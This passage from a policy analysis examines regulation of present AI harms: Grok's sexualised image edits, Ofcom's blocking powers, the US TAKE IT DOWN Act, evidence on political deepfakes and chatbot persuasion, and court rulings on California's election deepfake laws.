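The Asian blocks show that a government can cut off access to an AI service within days to deal with a present harm. Indonesia blocked Grok twelve days after the editing feature appeared, and it did not need a law about superintelligence or a forecast of catastrophe to do so. The harm was easy to observe because the images were public. But blocking a whole chatbot also stops people from using it for homework or translation, and it does not stop users in other countries from making images of Indonesian women.

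Britain can also block a service, but only if a court finds a blocking order appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. Ofcom said in February that it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee in October, Griffiths (2026) explained why even an interim order is slow. Ofcom must show that the company is probably breaking its duties, which in practice takes about as much evidence as a full order. Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, also wrote that Ofcom can begin the process only while a breach is continuing. A platform could therefore allow large numbers of abusive images for two weeks, then stop and avoid being blocked, though it could still be fined.

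He suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom impose interim requirements on companies in urgent cases, with limits and safeguards. Such a power would suit an episode like this better than a block, because Ofcom could have ordered X to switch off the editing of photographs of real people and left the rest of Grok running. X evidently had the technical means, since it restricted the feature itself. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate implies an average of about 273,000 sexualised images a day. At that rate, stopping them on 5 January instead of after 8 January would have prevented about a million, though the real figure would depend on how many were made on each of those days.

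Such a power would resemble the shutdown powers that supporters want for catastrophic risks, but those proposals would have been of little use against Grok's images. Britain's NC12 requires an AI to have compromised a computer network, which Grok had not done. Grok probably would not have met the American Kill Switch Act's definition of an incident either, because it was doing what its users asked. Critics of catastrophe laws can fairly point out that neither text covers one of the most visible AI harms of the year. Supporters can reply that responding to either kind of harm requires an official who can act before an investigation ends and a company that can comply at once.

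Fines are the main alternative, and Ofcom can impose up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. By October it had issued 31 fines under the Act, worth more than £7 million, but companies had paid only £135,000. Griffiths expects large firms to pay more reliably, because they usually have assets in Britain that Ofcom can pursue. Most of the fines so far went to small overseas services, so they are weak evidence of how X would respond.

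### Did attention to existential risk cause the delay?

None of the regulators cites concern about extinction in its explanation. Ofcom attributes the limits on its action to the scope of the Act, the evidence it must gather, the company's right to reply, and the role of the courts. Vergnolle blames X's weak risk assessments and describes pressure from the American government to scale back enforcement. She questions whether adding new rules, such as the EU ban on nudification tools that took effect that week, is better than enforcing the old ones.

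A regulator explaining its own powers may not know why Parliament failed to widen them, so its silence on the reason does not settle the question. A critic could argue that ministers spent 2024 and 2025 on the dangers of advanced models when they should have been closing the chatbot gap. The same department was responsible for online safety and the AI Security Institute, so it is plausible, though unproven, that the two competed for officials' time.

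The dates offer little support for the claim that emergency powers distract from present harms. The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, and much of its drafting predates the spread of AI chatbots. Implementation has been slow even where nobody disputes the Act's scope. Woodhouse (2026), in the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act*, expects full implementation only by mid-2027, and in September 2026 Ofcom (2026) was still telling platforms that they had weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. MPs did not debate NC12 until five months after the Grok images appeared. The government's own clause on inspecting AI companies, which Smith criticised, came in October, more than three months after the offence of supplying nudification tools took effect.

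## The TAKE IT DOWN Act

President Trump signed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* on 19 May 2025. The Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real photographs or deepfakes. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a request from the person in them. Prosecutors have used the Act several times, but there is still no public evidence on whether it has reduced the number of these images or the time they stay online.

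### From a Texas high school to a near-unanimous vote

In October 2023 a student at Aledo High School in North Texas edited photographs of other students to make them appear nude. Greeno (2025) puts the number of victims at nine, all girls. One of them, 14-year-old Elliston Berry, campaigned for a federal law, as did Francesca Mani, a victim of a similar incident in New Jersey. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, and Melania Trump promoted it. The Senate passed it unanimously in February 2025 and the House by 409 to 2 in April, according to the New Jersey State Bar Foundation. Beck, in *The Rabbit Hole*, reports that Senator Cory Booker briefly held up the bill over vague wording and broad criminal penalties, then relented under public pressure.

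The bill was unusually easy to support. Members of Congress had met the victims, and the harm had already happened, so nobody had to forecast it. The bill covered a narrow category of images that few people defend. It also gave platforms a simple duty, which was to remove an image when the person shown asked. California's SB 1047, by contrast, would have required AI developers to take reasonable care against disasters that had never happened. Some of the companies that the TAKE IT DOWN Act would regulate supported it. Even so, it was signed 19 months after the Aledo incident, and platforms then had another year to prepare.

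### What counts as a crime

To convict someone of publishing a sexual deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it without the person's consent and either intended or caused harm. They must also show that the person had not voluntarily exposed what the deepfake depicts in a public or commercial setting, and that what it depicts is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish a deepfake is a separate crime. Making one and keeping it private is a crime in Britain but not under the Act.

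The Act uses a 2022 law's definition of an intimate image, which covers nudity, sexual fluids and sexually explicit conduct. A realistic fake of a woman in a bikini does not qualify, so the Act would not cover many of the images Grok made. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) describes a newer trend on X of slightly altered pictures that put women in more revealing clothes than they wore. The Act would not cover most of these pictures either.

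A deepfake must also be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" to a reasonable person. This excludes cartoons and obvious parody, but a defendant might argue that it also excludes a clumsy fake, or one labelled as AI-generated. Beck reports that in the first case to end in a conviction, a victim could tell that the pictures were fake because the body looked nothing like hers. The defendant pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether that put the pictures outside the law.

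### One request from start to finish

Suppose a woman finds a sexual deepfake of herself on a social network and sends the platform a written request at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The request contains her signature, enough information to locate the image, a short statement that she believes in good faith that it is non-consensual, and her contact details. She does not need an account, and she can authorise somebody else to send the request for her. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and no later than 9 a.m. on Wednesday. By then it must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove any "known identical copies".

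Platforms usually find copies by computing a short code, called a hash, from each file and looking for matches. An ordinary hash changes if someone crops the picture or saves it in another format. Perceptual hashing can detect altered copies, but the Act does not clearly require it. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, says the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unclear. The woman may therefore have to send another request for a cropped copy.

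The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. In its guide for platforms, the FTC asks for more than the statute does. *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, by the law firm Wiley, says the agency's chairman also went beyond the statute in letters to large platforms.

| Stage | What the Act requires | What the FTC also recommends |
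|---|---|---|
| Making a request | A clear notice in plain language explaining how | A way to report directly from the image |
| Following it up | Nothing | A tracking number, and reasons for any refusal |
| Finding copies | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies | Hashing to stop the image from reappearing, and sharing hashes with other platforms |

If the image is still online on Wednesday, the woman can complain through a website described in the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The agency can investigate and seek a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. A platform that ignored 1,000 valid requests could face up to about $53 million if each counted as one violation. But the Act penalises a failure to "reasonably comply", so one late removal might not bring a penalty. The woman would receive none of the money, and the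 Act does not let her sue the platform.

The removal duty probably covers deepfakes, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction. The FTC reads the Act this way too. A platform could still argue that Congress left deepfakes out. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal analysis for legislators, notes that the criminal sections treat "digital forgeries" separately from real images, while the removal section mentions only "intimate visual depictions".

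### False notices and lawful speech

In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Miers (2025) accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery is a serious harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". Anyone who wants a lawful picture removed could sign a false request, and the Act contains no specific penalty for doing so. It also gives the person who posted the picture no right to appeal. American copyright law also makes platforms remove material on request, but it lets the person who posted the material file a counter-notice and makes people who knowingly lie in a request liable for damages.

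The platform's incentives make this worse. It risks a penalty if it refuses a valid request, while the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. Suppose a moderator thinks there is only a 2% chance that a suspicious request is valid. If the FTC penalised every wrongful refusal, leaving the image up would have an expected cost of

0.02 × $53,088 ≈ $1,062.

If the FTC penalised only one wrongful refusal in a thousand, the expected cost would be about $1. A proper human review could easily cost more than that, so a platform that cared only about money would remove the image without looking closely.

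Supporters can reply that only intimate images qualify for removal, so a platform could safely refuse a politician's request to take down an embarrassing speech. Wrongly removing a lawful nude picture for a few days is also usually much less serious than leaving a victim's image online while people argue about it.

This is a good defence for most requests, but the removal duty lacks some of the exceptions in the criminal offence. Publishing a newsworthy photograph of naked protesters would not be a crime, yet one of the protesters could ask a platform to take it down. Someone could also impersonate an adult performer to get her lawful videos removed. Congress could reduce both problems without slowing the removal of real victims' images. It could require platforms to notify whoever posted the image and offer a quick appeal after removal, and it could penalise deliberate lies in removal requests.

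The criminal part of the Act looks fairly safe in court. The Congressional Research Service notes that the highest courts of six states have upheld similar criminal laws against free-speech challenges, most of them under strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass. Courts have been less favorable to some laws on political deepfakes. The six state laws also mainly punished people who shared images, so the rulings offer little guidance on whether the government can require platforms to remove them. A platform could also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from many claims over what their users post, because the Act does not specify how the two laws interact.

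### Private messages, undiscovered images and the makers of tools

The Act exempts email and broadband providers but not encrypted messaging, and the FTC lists messaging among the services the Act covers. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company cannot search for copies of an image. Critics worry that companies will weaken encryption, or scan pictures on people's phones, to avoid penalties. The Act eases this worry somewhat by requiring companies to remove only the copies they know about. A court might also decide that sending a picture privately to one person is not publishing it, although the Congressional Research Service notes that a federal court treated Twitter's direct messages as publishing under a different law. An explicit exemption for encrypted messaging would have been clearer, but it would have left victims without help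 when an image spreads through a large group chat.

The removal duty applies only after somebody finds the image and reports it. Beck describes a 20-year-old Texan who allegedly published about 113 albums showing at least 50 women and girls, some made from high school yearbook pictures. Many of those victims might never have looked for themselves on a pornography site. But a platform often can't tell from a picture whether the person consented, so making it guess about every nude image would lead to many more wrongful removals. Hashing offers a compromise, because once a victim reports an image, services such as StopNCII.org can share its hash so that other platforms can recognise it. The Act leaves it voluntary for platforms to check uploads against these hashes, but Congress could require large platforms to do so.

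Even a prompt complaint may come too late to prevent most of the views. Suppose an image receives half of its eventual views on the first day, a quarter on the second, and so on. If the victim complained the moment it appeared and the platform took the full 48 hours to remove it, 75% of the views would already have happened. Removal would still matter, because a future employer or classmate could otherwise find the image years later.

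The Act imposes no specific duties on companies that make the tools. On 20 May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen services that digitally undress people, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), an article by NCOSE, a campaign group that supported the bill. In its template letter, the FTC objects that a service has no process for removing images, but does not object to the service making them. A company could therefore add a removal form and continue undressing people in photographs, unless some other law stopped it.

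Minnesota has tried to ban software that makes nonconsensual intimate images, and xAI sued in July to block the ban. Masnick (2026) thinks these apps deserve social shunning but considers the law badly drafted and clearly unconstitutional. Congress probably made the TAKE IT DOWN Act easier to pass and defend by not banning the software. But that choice also left victims to request removal one image at a time while the software stays available.

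### Enforcement so far

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. He harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images, and sent one victim's co-workers fake videos of her having sex with her father, according to the Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and had used over 100 web-based models. He pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in September.

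The length of that sentence is weak evidence about the Act, because Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and the single charge under the Act carried at most two years. His harassment began in December 2024, so most of it happened before the Act existed. But Ohio had no specific law on deepfakes, and the charge let prosecutors treat publishing them as a crime in its own right.

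The other results are easy to overstate, because officials have also acted against similar websites without relying on the Act.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Connection to the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against two men | Charged under it |
| 12 June | Federal agencies announced the seizure of CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which published sexual deepfakes of famous women | Seizure notices cite it |
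| 14 September | Manhattan's district attorney announced the seizure of 12 deepfake sites showing about 1,200 people | None; he cited New York law |
| 7 October | Federal prosecutors announced the seizure of two domains selling stolen intimate images | Not mentioned in the announcement |

The October case, described in the Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026), involved hacked pictures of young women and girls, including child sexual abuse material, so older laws already covered much of it. All these cases concern prolific offenders or large sites. Beck doubts that the Act will do as much about the ex-boyfriend or classmate who makes a few images, the kind of case that led Congress to pass it.

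The record on platforms is thinner. Before the deadline, the FTC (2026) wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, and it opened its complaints website on 19 May. By early December it had not announced a lawsuit under the Act or published the number of complaints. The FTC's *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026) advertises a December session to teach librarians about the law. Half a year is not long for a federal investigation, so the lack of a lawsuit does not show that the agency is neglecting the Act or that platforms are obeying it.

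### How to tell whether it works

There seems to be no independent test of removal times under the Act. Platforms could supply much of the missing information by publishing how many requests they receive, how many they refuse, and how long removals take. Somebody outside the company would need to check a sample, because a platform could report fast removals while taking down many lawful images. The number of complaints to the FTC would be a poor substitute, since it could rise because platforms were getting worse or because more victims had heard of the complaint website.

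Faster removal would not prove that there were fewer victims. To test whether there were, researchers could take random samples of public posts, as they did with Grok's images, and compare explicit deepfakes, which the Act covers, with near-nude fakes such as bikini pictures, which it mostly does not. If explicit images on a platform fell by 40% after May 2026 and near-nude ones by 10%, the Act could plausibly account for much of the difference, though it might not account for all of it, because some people may have switched to near-nude images to stay within the law. Others may have moved to private chats or foreign websites, which are hard to sample. Researchers would therefore also need to survey potential victims every year about whether anyone had made or shared such images of them.

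## Political deepfakes and disinformation: measured effects and contested laws

Political deepfakes do most of their damage by deceiving voters, whereas sexual deepfakes harm the people in them even if nobody believes them. Measuring the damage from political deepfakes therefore means finding out how much false material AI produces, how many people see and believe it, and whether it changes their votes or their trust. Researchers have found plenty of material and a fair amount of belief, but very little evidence that it has changed election results. Political deepfakes have also proved much harder to ban than sexual ones. A federal judge struck down two Californian laws in 2025, and British ministers rejected a ban in November 2026.

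### How much there is

Far fewer deepfakes appeared during the 2024 American presidential election than experts had feared. They had expected deepfakes to flood voters in the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found only 16 viral AI fakes during the British general election that July. Meta reported that AI content about politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. However, Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers may have missed the most convincing fakes.

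Kapoor and Narayanan, who also questioned the estimates of extinction risk, examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). Half involved no intent to deceive. Some Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI presenters to protect themselves from reprisals. Most of the deceptive items could have been made cheaply without AI, by editing a real clip or giving it a false caption.

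Those findings are out of date, because convincing video has since become much easier to make. In Britain, the non-profit group Reset Tech found more than 150 YouTube channels set up to promote anti-Labour stories, some of them fabricated. According to PoliticsHome, the channels produced over 56,000 videos and drew almost 1.2 billion views in 2025, an average of about 21,000 per video. One person can account for many views, though, and some may have come from outside Britain.

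American campaigns used AI openly in the 2026 midterms. Ridout and Franz had counted almost 170 AI-generated political ads by early October (*We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, 2026). Ten days later the count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had passed 220, and most of the ads did not tell viewers about the AI, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes the *New York Times* as finding that Republican campaigns and their allies had produced more than 80% of them. Some showed Democratic candidates beside polarising figures such as Hillary Clinton.

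The $137 million is about 1.3% of the $10.8 billion the research firm AdImpact forecast for all political advertising in that election cycle. The smaller figure covers every advertisement with AI-generated material, including obvious fantasy, so spending on deceptive deepfakes must have been lower.

### Who sees it and who believes it

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reports that in a survey from the 2024 British election, 60% of people said they had seen false or misleading election material within a week, and 46% were unsure whether they had seen a deepfake. People who are unsure cannot give researchers a reliable count of the deepfakes they saw.

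Experiments avoid this problem by showing people a known fake. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger presented Americans with invented scandals about a politician as video, audio or text. Nearly half of those who saw the deepfake video believed it, and about the same share believed the audio and text versions. The researchers made their videos several years ago, and newer ones may be more convincing. Still, the result suggests that it is easy to overestimate how much more persuasive a deepfake is than an ordinary lie.

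Viewers also cannot reliably pick out fakes. In 2024, Diel and colleagues reviewed 56 studies and found that people's average accuracy was about 56%, which was not clearly better than guessing.

A fake can also leave people unsure. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 British people versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. It left more of them uncertain than deceived, and those left uncertain trusted news on social media less. After a fake video in late 2025 showed George Freeman, a Conservative MP, defecting to Reform UK, he told the Commons that his constituents were "deeply confused", according to Parallel Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026).

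### Whether it changes votes

The best-known cases are poor evidence of whether deepfakes change election results. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them to stay at home for the primary, which he won easily. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing and announcing that the election was cancelled. She won with about 63% of first-preference votes. In Slovakia in 2023, a fake recording of the liberal leader Michal Šimečka discussing how to rig the vote spread two days before polling, and his party lost by about five points. Nobody has shown that the recording caused the defeat, although newspapers around the world cited this as the first election swung by a deepfake.

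The midterm results alone cannot show whether AI-generated political ads affected votes. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, points out that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas, and that Republicans suffered heavy losses. But Republicans made most of the AI ads in a bad year for their party, so the ads may have done nothing, reduced the losses slightly, or put voters off.

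Ordinary political ads are a better guide to how much deepfakes might sway voters. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments on American campaign ads with about 34,000 people and found that seeing an ad changed vote choice by 0.7 percentage points on average. A deepfake about as effective as a professional attack ad would therefore matter only in a very close race.

It would also be very hard to detect. Suppose two million people vote and the winner leads by 10,000. If 20% of voters, or 400,000 people, see a deepfake of the leading candidate, it reverses the result if it makes just over 5,000 of them switch to the rival:

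5,000 ÷ 400,000 = 1.25%.

An experiment comparing people who saw the fake with people who did not would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Most deepfake experiments have had a few thousand participants in total, so they can rule out a large effect on the average viewer but not one big enough to decide a close election.

### Chatbots that argue back

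A chatbot can answer each voter's objections, whereas a deepfake delivers the same message to everyone. The largest study of this is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, several of whom worked at Britain's AI Security Institute. In three experiments, almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group.

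Conversations with a model persuaded people considerably more than a short written message did, and at least a third of the effect remained a month later. Two widely feared techniques added little. Tailoring the arguments to a person's background raised the effect by less than a point, and using ten times as much computing to train a model raised it by about 1.6 points. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and telling it to fill its answers with facts and evidence increased it by up to 27%.

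The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the researchers told GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of methods moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among those who initially disagreed, but nearly a third of its claims were inaccurate. The models seem to have run short of good facts as they produced more claims, and the result does not show that false claims persuade better than true ones. Still, a campaign that cared only about persuading people would have a reason to accept the errors.

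In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of real candidates. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect the researchers cite for advertisements in earlier presidential elections. A model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the following year, voters who opposed a candidate moved about 10 points towards that candidate, perhaps because they had previously heard fewer arguments about the candidates. The models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

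These effects are much larger than any found for deepfakes, but the researchers paid people to take part. A campaign would first have to persuade voters to spend several minutes talking politics with its chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to allow for this and estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, against about $100 for ordinary campaign methods. But a chatbot would be much harder to use on a large scale, because few people would agree to the conversation.

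That obstacle may be shrinking, because more than a billion people now use AI assistants, many of them every week, and some ask about politics without any campaign recruiting them. The company that runs the assistant could influence far more voters than a campaign with its own chatbot. Deepfake laws would not apply, because no video or recording would falsely depict anyone.

### Are the fears exaggerated?

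Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They argued that false stories were already plentiful, and that making more of them does not give people more time or appetite to read them. Budak and colleagues add in *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* (2024) that most people see little false content, and that exposure is concentrated among a small group who already hold extreme views and look for it. The commentator Mike Masnick made a similar argument about law in an August 2026 post, collected on Techdirt's *deepfakes* page, writing that the EU's labelling rules address a threat that "never really materialized".

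This view has held up better than the predictions of 2024. It also explains why making fakes cheaper has not obviously made them more influential. But the argument that people have a limited appetite for misinformation applies best to those who seek out false stories. It applies less well to paid advertisements, which reach people who did not ask for them, and little to chatbots, which can include misinformation in answers to people who were not looking for it.

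Henry Ajder, a deepfake researcher, told PoliticsHome that dismissing the future risk was as irresponsible as overstating the past effects. He thinks newer video tools, such as Google's Veo 3, could still make a difference.

He and others also worry that people who know any video might be fake may stop believing real ones, even if no fake ever changes an election. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts shared this worry after a deepfake appeared in Talarico's race against Ken Paxton. A politician caught on camera could exploit the doubt by calling the recording fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

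In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing a scandal as misinformation. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans between 2020 and 2022, politicians who did this regained some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. People evidently still believed video at the time. Repeating the experiments now would be one of the most useful tests available, because if politicians could regain support by dismissing real videos, that would be new evidence that deepfakes do damage even when they fool nobody.

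The critics are therefore probably right that deepfakes have decided few, if any, elections so far. The evidence on slow changes in trust is weaker, and there is almost none on close contests. Supporters of regulation can reasonably say that a democracy should not wait for a stolen election before acting. Supporters of shutdown powers make the same argument about catastrophe, and its weakness in both cases is that it could justify almost any precaution.

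### California's laws in court

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed three laws on election deepfakes on 17 September 2024. Christopher Kohls, who had published a parody advertisement with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, sued the same day. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and the platforms X and Rumble later brought their own cases. Judge John Mendez heard the cases in federal court.

| Law | Whom it covered | Main requirement | Result |
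|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2839 | Anyone who distributed the content | Do not knowingly or recklessly spread materially deceptive election content near an election; label parody | Struck down in August 2025 under the First Amendment |
| AB 2655 | Platforms with at least a million Californian users | Remove or label such content after a report | Struck down in August 2025 under Section 230 |
| AB 2355 | Political committees | Label their own AI-generated advertisements | Not challenged in these cases |

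AB 2839 failed because American law protects much false speech. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, holding that falsity alone does not remove the First Amendment's protection. A state can punish fraud or defamation, which require proof of particular kinds of harm, but AB 2839 covered content likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Harming a rival's prospects is the normal purpose of political speech. The law also let any recipient of the content sue, including the candidate's supporters.

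A law that restricts political speech because of its content must be the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. Mendez accepted that protecting elections was important, but thought the state could rely on fact-checks, replies from candidates and narrower laws. In an earlier ruling he called the statute "a hammer instead of a scalpel". Its exception for parody was not enough, because parody still needed a label in letters as large as the largest text in the video. In Kohls's case, the label would have filled the screen and ruined the joke.

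Replies and fact-checks work less well against a fake released the night before a vote, because it may spread before anyone can answer it. This is the best argument for an emergency rule. But AB 2839 applied for 120 days before an election, when candidates usually have time to respond. A ban covering the last 48 hours would have been easier to defend, though the courts might still have rejected it.

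Mendez held that Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from claims over users' posts, overrode California's AB 2655, so he did not reach the free-speech question. The ruling matters less for federal legislation, such as the removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, than for state laws, because Congress can change its own statute.

The first of the two laws was in force for 15 days before Mendez blocked most of it, so counting statutes exaggerates how much California achieved against this present harm in 2024.

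### Labels

Rules that only require disclosure have done better in court. In 2010 the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold disclaimer requirements for election advertising, in the same case that removed limits on corporate political spending. Mendez at first left in place AB 2839's requirement that deceptive audio carry a spoken disclosure. He objected to the label on parody mostly because its size made the speech impossible.

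Laws on political deepfakes have worked poorly in practice. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, notes that no federal rule covers AI in political advertising. State laws vary, and Ridout and Franz blame this patchwork for the many midterm ads that carried no disclosure. A state could reasonably require labels on paid advertising, because a campaign knows how it made its own ads, but people posting anonymously on social networks will ignore the same rule.

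Labels can also mislead. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook and colleagues, 2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the ones without warnings. If honest campaigns label their AI images and dishonest campaigns don't, voters may trust the dishonest campaigns more. Campaigns may have another reason to leave labels off. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that labels on AI advertisements made people think worse of the candidate who ran them, even when the AI was not used to deceive.

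Automatic labelling depends on detection, or on AI tools adding a hidden mark to whatever they produce. Someone using an open-weight model can remove the code that adds the mark. Detection software has often performed poorly outside the laboratory. Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected deepfakes that had circulated in 2024 and found that open-source detectors performed 45% to 50% worse on them than on older test collections, though commercial detectors did better than the open-source ones.

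### Why British ministers refused a ban

During a Lords debate on 30 November 2026 about the Representation of the People Bill, which reforms British elections, several peers called for a ban on deepfakes of politicians and candidates. The government refused, saying there was no "reliable" way to tell whether AI had made something (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*).

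In a May 2024 debate, a minister in the previous government told peers that existing offences already covered the problem, listing foreign interference, false communications and offences under the Representation of the People Act (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Freeman's case showed how little these offences help. Meta told him that the video broke none of its rules. The police suggested a test case, but Freeman would have had to show psychological damage, and he did not want to tell voters that he couldn't take a joke. Mortimer reports that the police said the video did not meet the legal test for a crime.

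Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 forbids false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct during an election. It would not obviously apply to false statements about a sitting MP when no election is under way, or about his party. Full Fact called for stronger rules in the bill in its *Second reading briefing*. A defamation claim is possible, but LabourList (2025) points out that such a claim would take far too long to protect an election.

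The ministers' reason is a sound objection to automatic removal. Suppose platforms check a million political clips, of which 1% are deepfakes, with software that catches 95% of the deepfakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real clips. Removing every flagged clip would delete 9,500 deepfakes and 49,500 real clips, or about five real clips for every deepfake.

That objection is much weaker against a criminal offence. A prosecutor does not need software to prove that Freeman never announced his defection, because Freeman can testify that he didn't, and investigators can look for the files on the maker's computer. Parliament could also define the offence by the deception, regardless of how the video was made. Section 106 does not require anyone to identify AI. In 2010 an election court used it to remove Phil Woolas, a Labour MP who had won by 103 votes after his leaflets falsely accused his opponent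 of courting extremists. But the court ruled six months after the election, and a prosecution is useless if investigators cannot find whoever made the fake.

Politicians of several parties wanted action on political deepfakes. In a March committee session, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witnesses*, a member cited Conservative support for labelling AI political material and a Liberal Democrat call to make deepfakes an explicit part of section 106. Full Fact says it told a parliamentary committee that MPs could not add key amendments on media literacy and online safety because they fell outside the bill's scope. Fear of extinction is not among these explanations for the lack of a law.

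### Why intimate images are easier to regulate

Days before the summer debates on the bill, the government told platforms to take a much tougher approach to sexual deepfakes. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for AI and Online Safety* (2026) describes an amendment to Ofcom's codes that requires platforms to use perceptual hashing, or an equivalent, to stop people from resharing known intimate images. The software doesn't have to detect whether AI made a picture, since sharing a real intimate image without consent is just as illegal.

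Applying the same method to political deepfakes would cause trouble because it would also match copies shared to expose them. A television station might show the fake of Connolly to debunk it, or a voter might post it with the word "fake" across the top.

| | Intimate deepfake | Political deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it wrong | The person shown did not consent | It deceives people |
| Who can establish this | Usually the person shown | Often a court, if the meaning or intent is disputed |
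| Lawful uses | Few | Satire, criticism and news reporting |
| Who is harmed | Mainly the person shown | The person shown and everyone deceived |
| Risk of abusing a complaint system | Removal of lawful nude images | Removal of genuine footage that embarrasses a politician |

Whether a political video deceives anyone depends on how viewers interpret it, whereas consent concerns one person, who usually knows whether she gave it. An AI video of a minister burning banknotes might be a lie about an event or a joke about his budget, and the minister should not be the one to decide which. Freeman himself told MPs that they must defend satire. The main victim may also be someone other than the person shown. If thousands of people stay at home because a deepfake convinced them that an election was cancelled, the harm falls on them and on everyone whose preferred candidate loses, and each person's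 claim may be too weak to take to court.

"Present harms" is therefore a poor category for deciding what to regulate. Asking legislators to work on deepfakes and disinformation before superintelligence means asking for two very different kinds of law. A law on intimate images has a clear trigger and a victim who can report the harm. A law on political deception requires officials to judge contested speech, and its benefits are nearly as hard to measure as those of a shutdown power, because it would matter most in a close election, which is rare. More parliamentary time would probably improve laws on intimate images, but on political deception it might only produce another law like AB 2839.

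Some political falsehoods are easier to handle because an election authority can check them in minutes, such as false claims about the date of an election, where to vote or whether a candidate has withdrawn. The Supreme Court wrote in 2018 that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A law limited to such facts would have covered the Irish deepfake's claim that voting was cancelled without restricting Kohls's parody, but it would not have helped Freeman.

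Britain's election regulator, the Electoral Commission, is building an AI system to warn candidates of significant deepfakes within three hours of posting, according to Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*. This approach requires no ban. The commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, thinks a fake withdrawal like the one in Ireland would move a significant number of British votes. The system will make mistakes, since it faces the same detection problem that ministers cited. But a false alarm would only lead a candidate to check a genuine video, while a correct warning would give her most of a day to reply to a fake posted the morning before the vote.

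## The EU AI Act: one law for both kinds of harm

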